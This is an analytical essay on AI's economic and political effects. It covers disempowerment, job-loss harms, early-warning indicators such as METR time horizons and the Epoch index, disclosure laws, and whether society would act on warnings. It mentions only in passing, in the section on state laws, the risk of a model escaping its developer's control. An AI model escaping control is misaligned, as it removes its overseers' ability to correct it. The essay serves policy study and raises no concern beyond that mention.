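*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disputes the conclusion that *everyone* would lose power. It argues that people would still own the machines and receive the income from them, and that governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. The heads of governments and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. It therefore guesses that a scenario in which AI reliably did what its owners wanted and all humans still lost power is about ten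 times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the strongest version of the argument, but people who own no shares and have no influence may not care whether a few executives hold the power or nobody does. Thompson and colleagues add that AI companies' owners might use political power to change how income is shared, and then workers might not even receive the wages that Restrepo's rule implies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) gives reasons why AI could differ from earlier automation, including its worldwide reach and importance to national security.

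Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work, though they still need people to staff their hospitals and armies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies provide generous services but give citizens little say in government. Existing institutions therefore seem to matter a great deal.

The critics also argue that society can respond, with AI's help, to a gradual problem as it appears. That works only if people notice the problem while they still have enough influence to act. For example, a law protecting voters' power would be easier to pass while the government still needed their taxes.

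### Health, status and community

Losing a job can do lasting harm beyond the lost pay. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rates were 50–100% higher than expected in the first year after the loss, and still 10–15% higher twenty years later.

Whole communities can suffer too. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes an Austrian village after its factory closed. The villagers had much more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in community life. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *When Work Disappears* (2019) that competition from Chinese imports reduced marriage and increased early deaths among young men in the American areas it hit hardest.

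These studies may be a poor guide to a world where most people don't need to work. The people in them lost income as well as work, and most other people still had jobs, which matters because status depends partly on comparison. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found that unemployment did less harm to British men's well-being where more of the people around them were also unemployed. Mass automation could therefore hurt each person less, especially if incomes held up, but it could also hurt them more because they would have no new job to look forward to.

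Some people would be glad to stop working. O'Neill and colleagues cite findings that jobs that are easier to automate tend to be less satisfying, though those findings predate generative AI. Restrepo worries about people whose work makes them feel useful. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the automated economy Restrepo describes, hardly anything would change. Replacing workers' pay wouldn't make them feel useful again.

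### What can be forecast?

Forecasting an effect requires something to measure and a past pattern that is likely to continue. Few of these effects have both.

| Effect | What anyone can say in advance |
|---|---|
| Pay in different occupations over a few years | A conditional forecast, if the pace of AI adoption is known |
| Total labour income and tax revenue | A calculation from growth and the labour share, both of which are uncertain |
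| Labour share after full automation | Probably much lower, but with no reliable date |
| Incomes in exporting countries | Which industries are exposed, but not whether cheaper products would make up for the losses |
| Health after ordinary job loss | A rough forecast from past layoffs |
| Health and status if few people work | A description of possibilities |
| Citizens' political influence | A description of possibilities, since no state has been able to do without most people's work |

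## Which indicators could give early warning?

Nobody can forecast most of AI's social effects years ahead, so people who want notice of them have to watch for early signs. A good indicator passes four tests:

- It moves before the change does, and early enough for someone to act.
- It gives few false alarms.
- Somebody publishes it promptly.
- Companies can't easily push it up or down to suit themselves.

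The second test is harder to pass than it looks, because sharp changes are rare. Suppose they happen in 5% of years, and an indicator catches 90% of them but also goes off in 10% of ordinary years. In 200 years it would give 9 real warnings and 19 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

### Artificial canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for choosing what to watch, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. It has three steps:

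1. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, such as the things AI can't yet do but would need to do to reach HLMI.
2. They draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to the ones that depend on it.
3. They pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks an important later step. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone applied this method to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), using interviews in which 25 experts had named the main limits of machine learning. They drew the arrows themselves and identified three candidate canaries: the ability to break an input into separate parts and recombine them, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that can't be observed directly, such as another person's intentions. They suggested a low bar for calling something a canary because they preferred a few false alarms to a missed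 warning. They acknowledged that the method works only if there is a time lag between a canary and what follows it, and that a good map could show developers what to work on next.

In this example, Cremer and Whittlestone expected the first canary to enable mathematical reasoning, among other things, and flexible memory to enable continual learning. AI now proves famous conjectures but still can't learn a job the way a new employee does. The first canary had no agreed test, so it couldn't have warned mathematicians of what happened in 2026. The method is more useful when the milestones are measurable. For example, if AI research depends on judgment about which experiments to run, tests of that judgment could be better canaries than tests of coding.

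### Measures of what AI can do

The best-known capability measure is METR's task time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that can be written as:

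chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 0.86, the AI completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 200-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can complete, not how long it can work alone.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times for earlier periods. The last column below shows how long it would take at each pace to go from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year (50 weeks).

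| Trend | Doubling time | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.0 years |
| From 2023, measured in January 2026 | 131 days | 2.0 years |
| From 2024, measured in January 2026 | 89 days | 1.4 years |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.7 years |

A one-year horizon wouldn't mean AI could do everything an employee does in a year. METR (2026) calls speculation about such long horizons "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained and most human work that takes months involves other people.

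The growth rate of AI time horizons is a more reliable indicator than their level. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest pace, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed doubling times by less than 10%. The trend also needs careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reports that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising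 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale and gives more credit for hard tests, so it can compare models that never took the same ones. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

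A single overall score can hide differences between skills. In September, Barry and Lee of Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points below it on software. Small changes in the index may also not reflect real progress, since the same GPT-6 Astra model scored 166 overall in September and 169 by November. Nor does a point on the index have a fixed meaning for employers.

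Both measures probably exaggerate how close AI is to doing ordinary jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons predicted from ECI scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, so a model predicted to manage an eight-hour task would manage about 15 minutes of real work at OpenAI. The gap partly reflects messier tasks and stricter judges, and people disagree about what it means.

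Capability measures give early warning because scores rise before firms change how they work. They are also fairly prompt. METR takes a week or two to evaluate a model, though it skips some, and outsiders can't see models that companies keep private. The measures are less good at resisting gaming. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train on similar ones. Comparing several measures helps with this. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three of them. The exception was a coding test that allowed few attempts and no outside tools, which developers have had less reason to train for.

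### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Staff at an AI company could see the fastest kind of takeoff coming before anyone else. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages, and each suggests something to measure:

1. Better models do more research work. A company could test this by assigning tasks at random to researchers with and without AI, and comparing how long they take.
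2. More research work adds up to more research, even if the company has no extra chips for experiments. Progress should then speed up while computing stays on its old path.
3. More research produces better models. If each gain takes less effort than the last, the loop is getting stronger, and if each takes more, it may fade.

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Davidson took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and part of the recent speed-up came from a new training method, not from extra research. The most worrying sign would be a speed-up that kept growing each quarter without faster growth in computing power. Counts of code written and employees' guesses about their own productivity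 are much weaker signs.

Outsiders can test whether models have the judgment that research requires. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came with new tasks for this. In one, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If models begin to design tests that METR adopts, that would be a good early warning of automated research.

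Evidence from inside laboratories is available earliest, but it is not published promptly. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and no other developer has published an assessment with comparable access.

### Usage, vacancies and payrolls

The Anthropic Economic Index, published since February 2025, tracks what people use Claude for. Software sorts a sample of conversations by work task, using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. It also separates automation, where someone hands over a task, from augmentation, where they work on it with Claude. A rising share of automation in bookkeeping tasks could be visible well before bookkeepers lost their jobs.

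A rise in automation could also be a false alarm. In August 2025 automation made up 49% of conversations in the Claude app and overtook augmentation for the first time. By November it had fallen back to 45%, possibly because Anthropic had added features that encouraged people to work with Claude for longer. The index covers only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic decides what to release and when. Businesses that run Claude inside their own software automate much more than people using the app, so trends in the app may not reflect what large employers are doing.

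Job vacancies should fall before employment does, because a firm can stop advertising jobs long before it fires anyone. Recruitment websites publish vacancy figures within days, while the official American survey takes about five weeks. But vacancies can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. American job openings fell by about a third between March 2022 and late 2024, mostly as the economy cooled after the pandemic and interest rates rose, and mass unemployment did not follow.

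Payroll companies know within weeks who is still being paid, but researchers have to get access to the records and decide what to look for. The first payroll study of young workers in AI-exposed jobs appeared almost three years after ChatGPT. Official employment figures come out monthly, and fuller counts from employers' tax records take about five months. Lee (2026) adds in *Position* that response rates to government surveys are falling and private data can be selective and hard to check.

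Surveys can also miss a sharp change in a small group. Suppose a monthly survey includes 500 young people who work in, or are looking for work in, a few exposed occupations. Normally 4% of them, or 20 people, start a new job each month. Then AI arrives and hiring falls by a quarter overnight, to 3%, or 15 people. The margin of error for one month is:

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 1.7 percentage points

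Any monthly reading from 2.3% to 5.7% would look normal, so a reading of 3% would alarm nobody. Averaging several months shrinks the margin of error, but an 80% chance of detecting the fall requires about six months of data. Publication takes another month, so a ministry would probably learn of the fall after about seven months, or later if it waited to see whether the fall was seasonal.

### What interest rates could reveal

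In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that bond markets should react to AI long before it transforms the economy. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (rates after inflation) have to rise. A standard approximation is:

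real interest rate = impatience + s × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

The number s describes how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and economists often set it near one. With 1% for impatience, an s of one and 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. Expected growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. With growth still at 2%, a 10% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 13%. Chow and colleagues also found that real rates had tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Since long-term rates were low in early 2023, they concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon.

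Rates would react much less if investors thought such a future was possible but unlikely. Suppose they see a 20% chance that, before a ten-year bond pays out, AI will make the payment worthless to them by either killing them or making them enormously rich. They would pay 20% less for the bond, which adds about 2.3 percentage points to its yearly return. The same 20% chance would add only 0.75 points to the yearly return on a 30-year bond.

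The real yield on ten-year American government bonds rose from about 1.5% at the start of 2023 to about 1.9% at the end of 2025. Even if AI explained the whole rise, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years by only about four percentage points. Heavy government borrowing could explain the rise just as well. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas a growing belief in either outcome should have raised them.

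Interest rates might not rise even if people expect human-level AI, because those who expect it to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If half of savers expected riches and half expected to lose their wages, rates might hardly move. Correct forecasts are also hard to profit from. A trader who bets against bonds may lose money for years before rates rise, and can't spend the winnings after a catastrophe. People who expect to be rich could borrow and spend now, but few banks would lend them much on that basis.

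Investors may also be wrong. Share prices hit a record in February 2020, weeks after news of the coronavirus became public. Low interest rates are therefore fair evidence that investors don't expect a transformation, but much weaker evidence that one won't happen.

Share prices have moved far more. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by almost 80% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, with AI companies providing much of the gain. It is hard to know what that means, because a share's value depends on interest rates as well as profits:

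share price = next year's profit / (return investors require − growth of profits)

If a company will earn $10 a share next year, investors require a 7% annual return and profits grow by 3% a year, the share is worth $250. If expected growth rises to 5%, the price doubles to $500. But if faster growth also raises the required return to 9%, the price goes back to $250. Explosive growth could therefore leave share prices flat, while prices could rise sharply because investors expect a few companies to make high profits from fairly ordinary AI, or because of a bubble.

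Market prices also swing too much for a single week's change to be a useful signal. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of their November 2026 debut, as Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. Bond and share prices respond quickly and are hard for an AI company to manipulate for long, but too many other things affect them for them to give a clear warning. In a 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list them alongside electricity prices, new industries and the labour share, and argue for watching several indicators together because no single one has a clear threshold.

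### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Serious safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
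| Risks from models used only inside the company | Regular summaries to the state, usually every three months | Covered in the framework |

SB 53 also makes developers publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. The summaries about internal models could give California's emergency services office some notice that the public doesn't get, because the office doesn't publish them.

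Both laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. Neither requires a company to publish how much AI is speeding up its research, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, or which jobs its customers are automating. Cotra quotes Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for accelerated progress. That statement came in a stock-market filing that a private company wouldn't have had to make, not in a report under either law.

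Employment law has similar gaps. American employers with at least 100 staff generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York's notice form includes a question about whether automation is a reason. But a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave doesn't have to file a notice, and AI seems to have affected young workers this way so far.

### How much notice each indicator could give

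The table ranks the indicators by how much useful notice they give, from most to least. The lengths of notice are rough judgments and assume that someone with access is monitoring the indicators.

| Indicator | Who could see it first | Notice it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | Company staff, then assessors they let in | Several months to over a year before very rapid progress; for the public, perhaps none |
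| Time horizons, the ECI and tests of judgment | AI specialists, then anyone who follows them | Months for new capabilities, and one to several years for job losses |
| AI use by task | AI companies, then economists | Six months to two years for job losses |
| Vacancies | Recruitment websites, then labour ministries | A few months for job losses |
| Payroll records and official employment | Payroll companies, then ministries | None for the first people affected, perhaps a year or more for later ones |
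| Real interest rates | Everyone at once | Years in theory, but no clear signal so far |
| Share prices | Everyone at once | Unclear, because a rise has too many possible causes |

For people outside the companies, capability measures are the best place to start, because they are public and move early. A labour ministry should pair them with data on AI use, since high scores alone would have produced false alarms about jobs for several years. Requiring two indicators to agree can prevent many false alarms. If a second indicator were as accurate as the one in the 200-year example and its errors were unrelated, the pair would give about eight real warnings and two false ones, instead of nine real and 19 false. In practice the errors would overlap, because excitement about AI affects test scores, usage and share prices together. The ministry would also lose some notice by waiting for the slower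 indicator.

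## Would society act on a warning?

An early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people wouldn't act on warnings about human-level AI, because no event would ever make it socially safe to do so. Grace (2021) replied that people rarely need such an event. The public and political response to AI in 2026 gives some idea of who was right.

### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

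Most fire alarms go off when there is no fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of danger than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky thought people leave anyway because everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for going. He applied this to AI roughly as follows:

1. When a danger is ambiguous, people hold back because they don't want to look frightened. They mistake this reluctance for doubt about the danger.
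2. An alarm would free them to act by making it obvious to everyone that acting is acceptable.
3. Every advance in AI will be open to argument until human-level AI exists, so no advance can serve as an alarm.
4. People who wait for an alarm will wait too long, and should decide now on the evidence they have.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for the third step. When a machine does something impressive, observers can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Researchers also tend to judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Even people about to succeed can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction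 in uranium was impossible, and produced one in 1942.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom thought human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

Experts' poor record on AI since then supports this part of the argument, but it shows only that warnings will be unclear, not that people need a clear one before they act. For that psychological claim, Yudkowsky relied mainly on one experiment.

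### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. They varied who else was in the room.

| People in the room | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of participants reported it |
| Three ordinary participants | Nobody reported it in five of eight groups |

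If each member of a group had been as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, the chance of at least one report would have been:

1 − 0.25³ = 98%

The actual figure was three of eight groups (38%). The sample is small, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

It is less clear why people stayed. Hardly any described being embarrassed. They said they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. Latané and Darley suspected that people had treated the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Grace adds that in an earlier experiment by the same pair, people were slower to react in company even when the others couldn't see what they did, which is hard to explain by embarrassment.

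The two explanations have different implications for AI. If people don't act because others seem calm, then learning that many of those others are worried should help, even without an alarm. If they don't act because they fear embarrassment, they also need to know that others will accept their concern.

The experiment is good evidence that a group can react more slowly than its members would alone, but much weaker evidence that a whole society will fail to act for years. The participants had only minutes, while people have argued about AI in public for a decade. The smoke was also harmless, so the experiment didn't test how groups behave when the danger is real and getting worse.

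### Grace's reply

Grace accepted that fear of being judged makes people less cautious, but doubted that fire alarms remove that fear. In a filmed rerun of the experiment that added a ringing alarm, people sitting with calm actors still stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for instructions, and left when a person in a vest told them to. Alarms probably save lives mainly by waking people up or alerting them to a fire they can't see. They also give nervous people a reason for leaving that they can cite instead of their own fear.

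On this account, a group usually starts to act through a gradual exchange. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks so too, and a third goes to look. Anyone who leaves early makes leaving less embarrassing for the next person. Evidence about AI can help in the same gradual way, because mentioning a striking new model is easier than announcing that you are afraid.

Grace also pointed out that people *build* fire alarms. They decide how much smoke should set one off and make the rule that everyone must then go outside. They do this long before any fire, when being cautious doesn't make them look scared. Governments could likewise decide in advance which measurements of AI would trigger which response.

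This seems a better description than Yudkowsky's of how people come to take risks seriously, but it is only partly reassuring. Persuading people this way takes time, and Grace admitted that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". Even unmistakable evidence may not settle what to do. The bombing of Hiroshima was a very clear signal, yet Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

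### Ozone, climate change and Covid-19

Grace listed several risks that people took seriously without a single alarm, though the ozone example came from a quick look at Wikipedia. The fuller history mostly supports the example. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences backed the hypothesis in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC sprays two years later. Scientists didn't report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. About two dozen governments signed a treaty limiting CFCs in 1987, so the hole may well have worked as a kind of alarm, but the first bans came years before anyone knew about it.

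The scientific evidence for climate change was similarly strong by the 1990s, and governments signed a treaty on it in 1992. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Governments had more success with the ozone layer mostly because the task was easier. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and they found affordable substitutes. The ozone treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so countries gained little by refusing to join. Cutting carbon emissions meant changing how nearly everyone travels, heats buildings and makes things, and a country that held back could still benefit from other countries' cuts.

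Covid-19 is the most worrying case, because the evidence was clear and many governments still acted late. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Italy locked down on 9 March, when its northern hospitals were already overwhelmed. Britain saw this happening but waited another two weeks to lock down. If infections double every three and a half days, a two-week delay multiplies them by 16.

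Preparation helped at this stage, though more information would not have helped much. South Korea and the United States found their first cases at almost the same time. South Korea had changed its rules after a 2015 outbreak of a related virus so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved one on 4 February, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. American officials relied on a government test that turned out to be faulty, and didn't let most other laboratories use their own tests until the end of the month.

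| | Ozone | Climate | Covid-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Decades | Decades | Weeks | Months to decades, depending on the path |
| Who must change first | A few manufacturers | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | A few developers |
| Cost of acting | Low, with substitutes | High | Very high, but temporary | Possibly very high, if it delays large benefits |
| Gain from holding back while others act | Small | Large | Small | Large, for companies and countries |

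Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a similar concentration among CFC producers helped make ozone depletion manageable. But the AI companies and their governments are rivals, so each may fear that the others will get ahead if it slows down. In the fastest scenarios, they would also have to respond almost as quickly as governments did to Covid-19. CFCs could be replaced with substitutes, but AI has no obvious equivalent, because much of what makes it dangerous also makes it valuable.

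### The economists' letter

The closest thing to an alarm in 2026 was a letter that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released on 13 July. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the total was close to 2,000 within days. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic.

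The four-sentence letter warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

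This looks like the kind of social permission that Yudkowsky thought would never come, since an economist who publicly worries about AI can now point to 16 Nobel laureates. It also fits Grace's account, because people created the signal themselves as evidence accumulated, rather than in response to a single AI result.

But the signatories agreed on very little beyond the need to do something. Axios attributes the broad support to "tight and vague" wording. Daron Acemoglu, who says that the pursuit of human-level AI is in effect a plan to push people out of meaningful work, signed the same text as executives whose companies are pursuing it. Signatories also didn't have to expect heavy job losses. A *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier found that eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We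 Must Act Now* (2026).

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and thought those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. The smoke-filled room is a poor model of this disagreement because nobody in it thought leaving would do harm, whereas Cochrane thinks acting early on AI would. Some of the inaction on AI therefore comes from a considered view that early action is harmful, and an alarm would not change that view.

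### From concern to action

Two large American polls in September 2026 asked about both worry over AI and AI policy. For one, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

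| | Share of American adults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Concern** | | |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | Labow |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| **Stated support** | | |
| Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Slow the development of powerful AI | 47% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
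| Stop it until people can evaluate its safety | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, although the exact figures depended on the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

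These are American attitudes. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. If a government wanted other countries to slow down with it, their voters might see no reason to.

Americans were already worried about AI before the autumn. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, almost the same share as AP-NORC found in September. Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53%. The September polls were too early to capture any reaction to the many mathematical results in October or to November's evidence that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

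Over a longer period, concern has grown mainly among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed near 45%. Grace had described how a fear can become a sign of political loyalty, which makes it easy for people on one side to express and harder for people on the other. AI has not become as partisan an issue as climate change, since 54% of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats.

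A person can favour safety standards in a poll without giving anything up or caring much about the issue. Hardly any Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem at the end of 2025. Worried voters also have no obvious party to support. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that none of the three proposals had a timetable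 for a vote.

By early December the proposals had become more alike. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but that President Donald Trump has resisted one for fear of losing ground to China.

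Federal agencies have done more than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The National Security Agency called for "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings. This is the clearest case of officials reacting to a particular advance that autumn. It was also unusually easy to act on, because the threat was specific, an agency was already responsible for it, and people could start on the remedy the next day, none of which was true of the economists' letter.

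### Information, agreement or the ability to act?

Yudkowsky was right that no single AI result would persuade everyone, since forecasters still disagreed widely after the mathematical breakthroughs. But he seems to have been wrong about what would hold people back. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might threaten human survival, so fear of looking foolish can't be the main obstacle to action any more.

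Yudkowsky has one good answer to this. In 2017 he allowed that *very soon before the end* the signs might become so blatant that people would feel able to say human-level AI was perhaps ten years away. The economists' letter, which warned about the next ten years, came close to that. Grace's gradual process will have worked with time to spare if AI takes decades to transform society, but too late to be much use if it takes two years, and we can't tell from the polls which it will be.

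Society mainly lacks agreement on a particular response to the dangers of AI, and an organisation with the staff and legal power to carry it out. Lack of agreement about the danger itself is a smaller obstacle. Outsiders still can't see most of the evidence on how fast AI is speeding up AI research, and nobody knows when job losses will become large, but these gaps don't explain why Congress has passed none of the safety measures that most voters support.

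Having a regulator in place beforehand could matter more than getting an earlier warning. Suppose a clear sign appears 18 months before a dangerous capability. Congress takes 12 months to pass a law, and the new regulator takes another 12 to hire staff and design its tests, so it is ready six months too late. If the warning came three months earlier, the regulator would still be three months late. If the regulator already existed and only had to wait for Congress to approve the response, it would be ready six months early, even with the original 18 months' warning.

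Setting up a regulator in advance also takes agreement, so the two shortages are hard to separate. In South Korea, a smaller outbreak five years before Covid-19 produced that agreement. A limited AI accident might do the same, but nobody can rely on an accident being both serious enough to change the law and mild enough to recover from.

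## Which preparations make sense before the answer is known?

Besides setting up a regulator early, governments could collect better data, repair unemployment insurance, retrain workers, change what they tax, get ready to pay people who can't find work, and give themselves legal powers to slow AI down. The table sorts these by how long they take and how they would fare if AI's effects turned out small. The times are rough judgments for the United States, counted from the decision to go ahead.

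| Preparation | Time until it works | If AI's effects turn out small |
|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI use and jobs | One to two years | Still useful, since the data would show that the effects were small |
| Unemployment insurance that pays quickly | Two to five years, mostly for new computer systems | Still useful in ordinary recessions |
| Retraining | Months to two years per worker, longer to build good programmes | Useful for jobs that employers already struggle to fill |
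| Moving taxes from wages to capital | Two years or more | Could discourage investment for little gain |
| Investment accounts for everyone | A decade or more for savings to grow | People still own the savings |
| Cash for people without work | Weeks with a good payment system, years without one | Expensive if already running, cheap if on standby |
| Emergency powers over AI | One to three years for a law and staff | Cheap if unused, but open to misuse |

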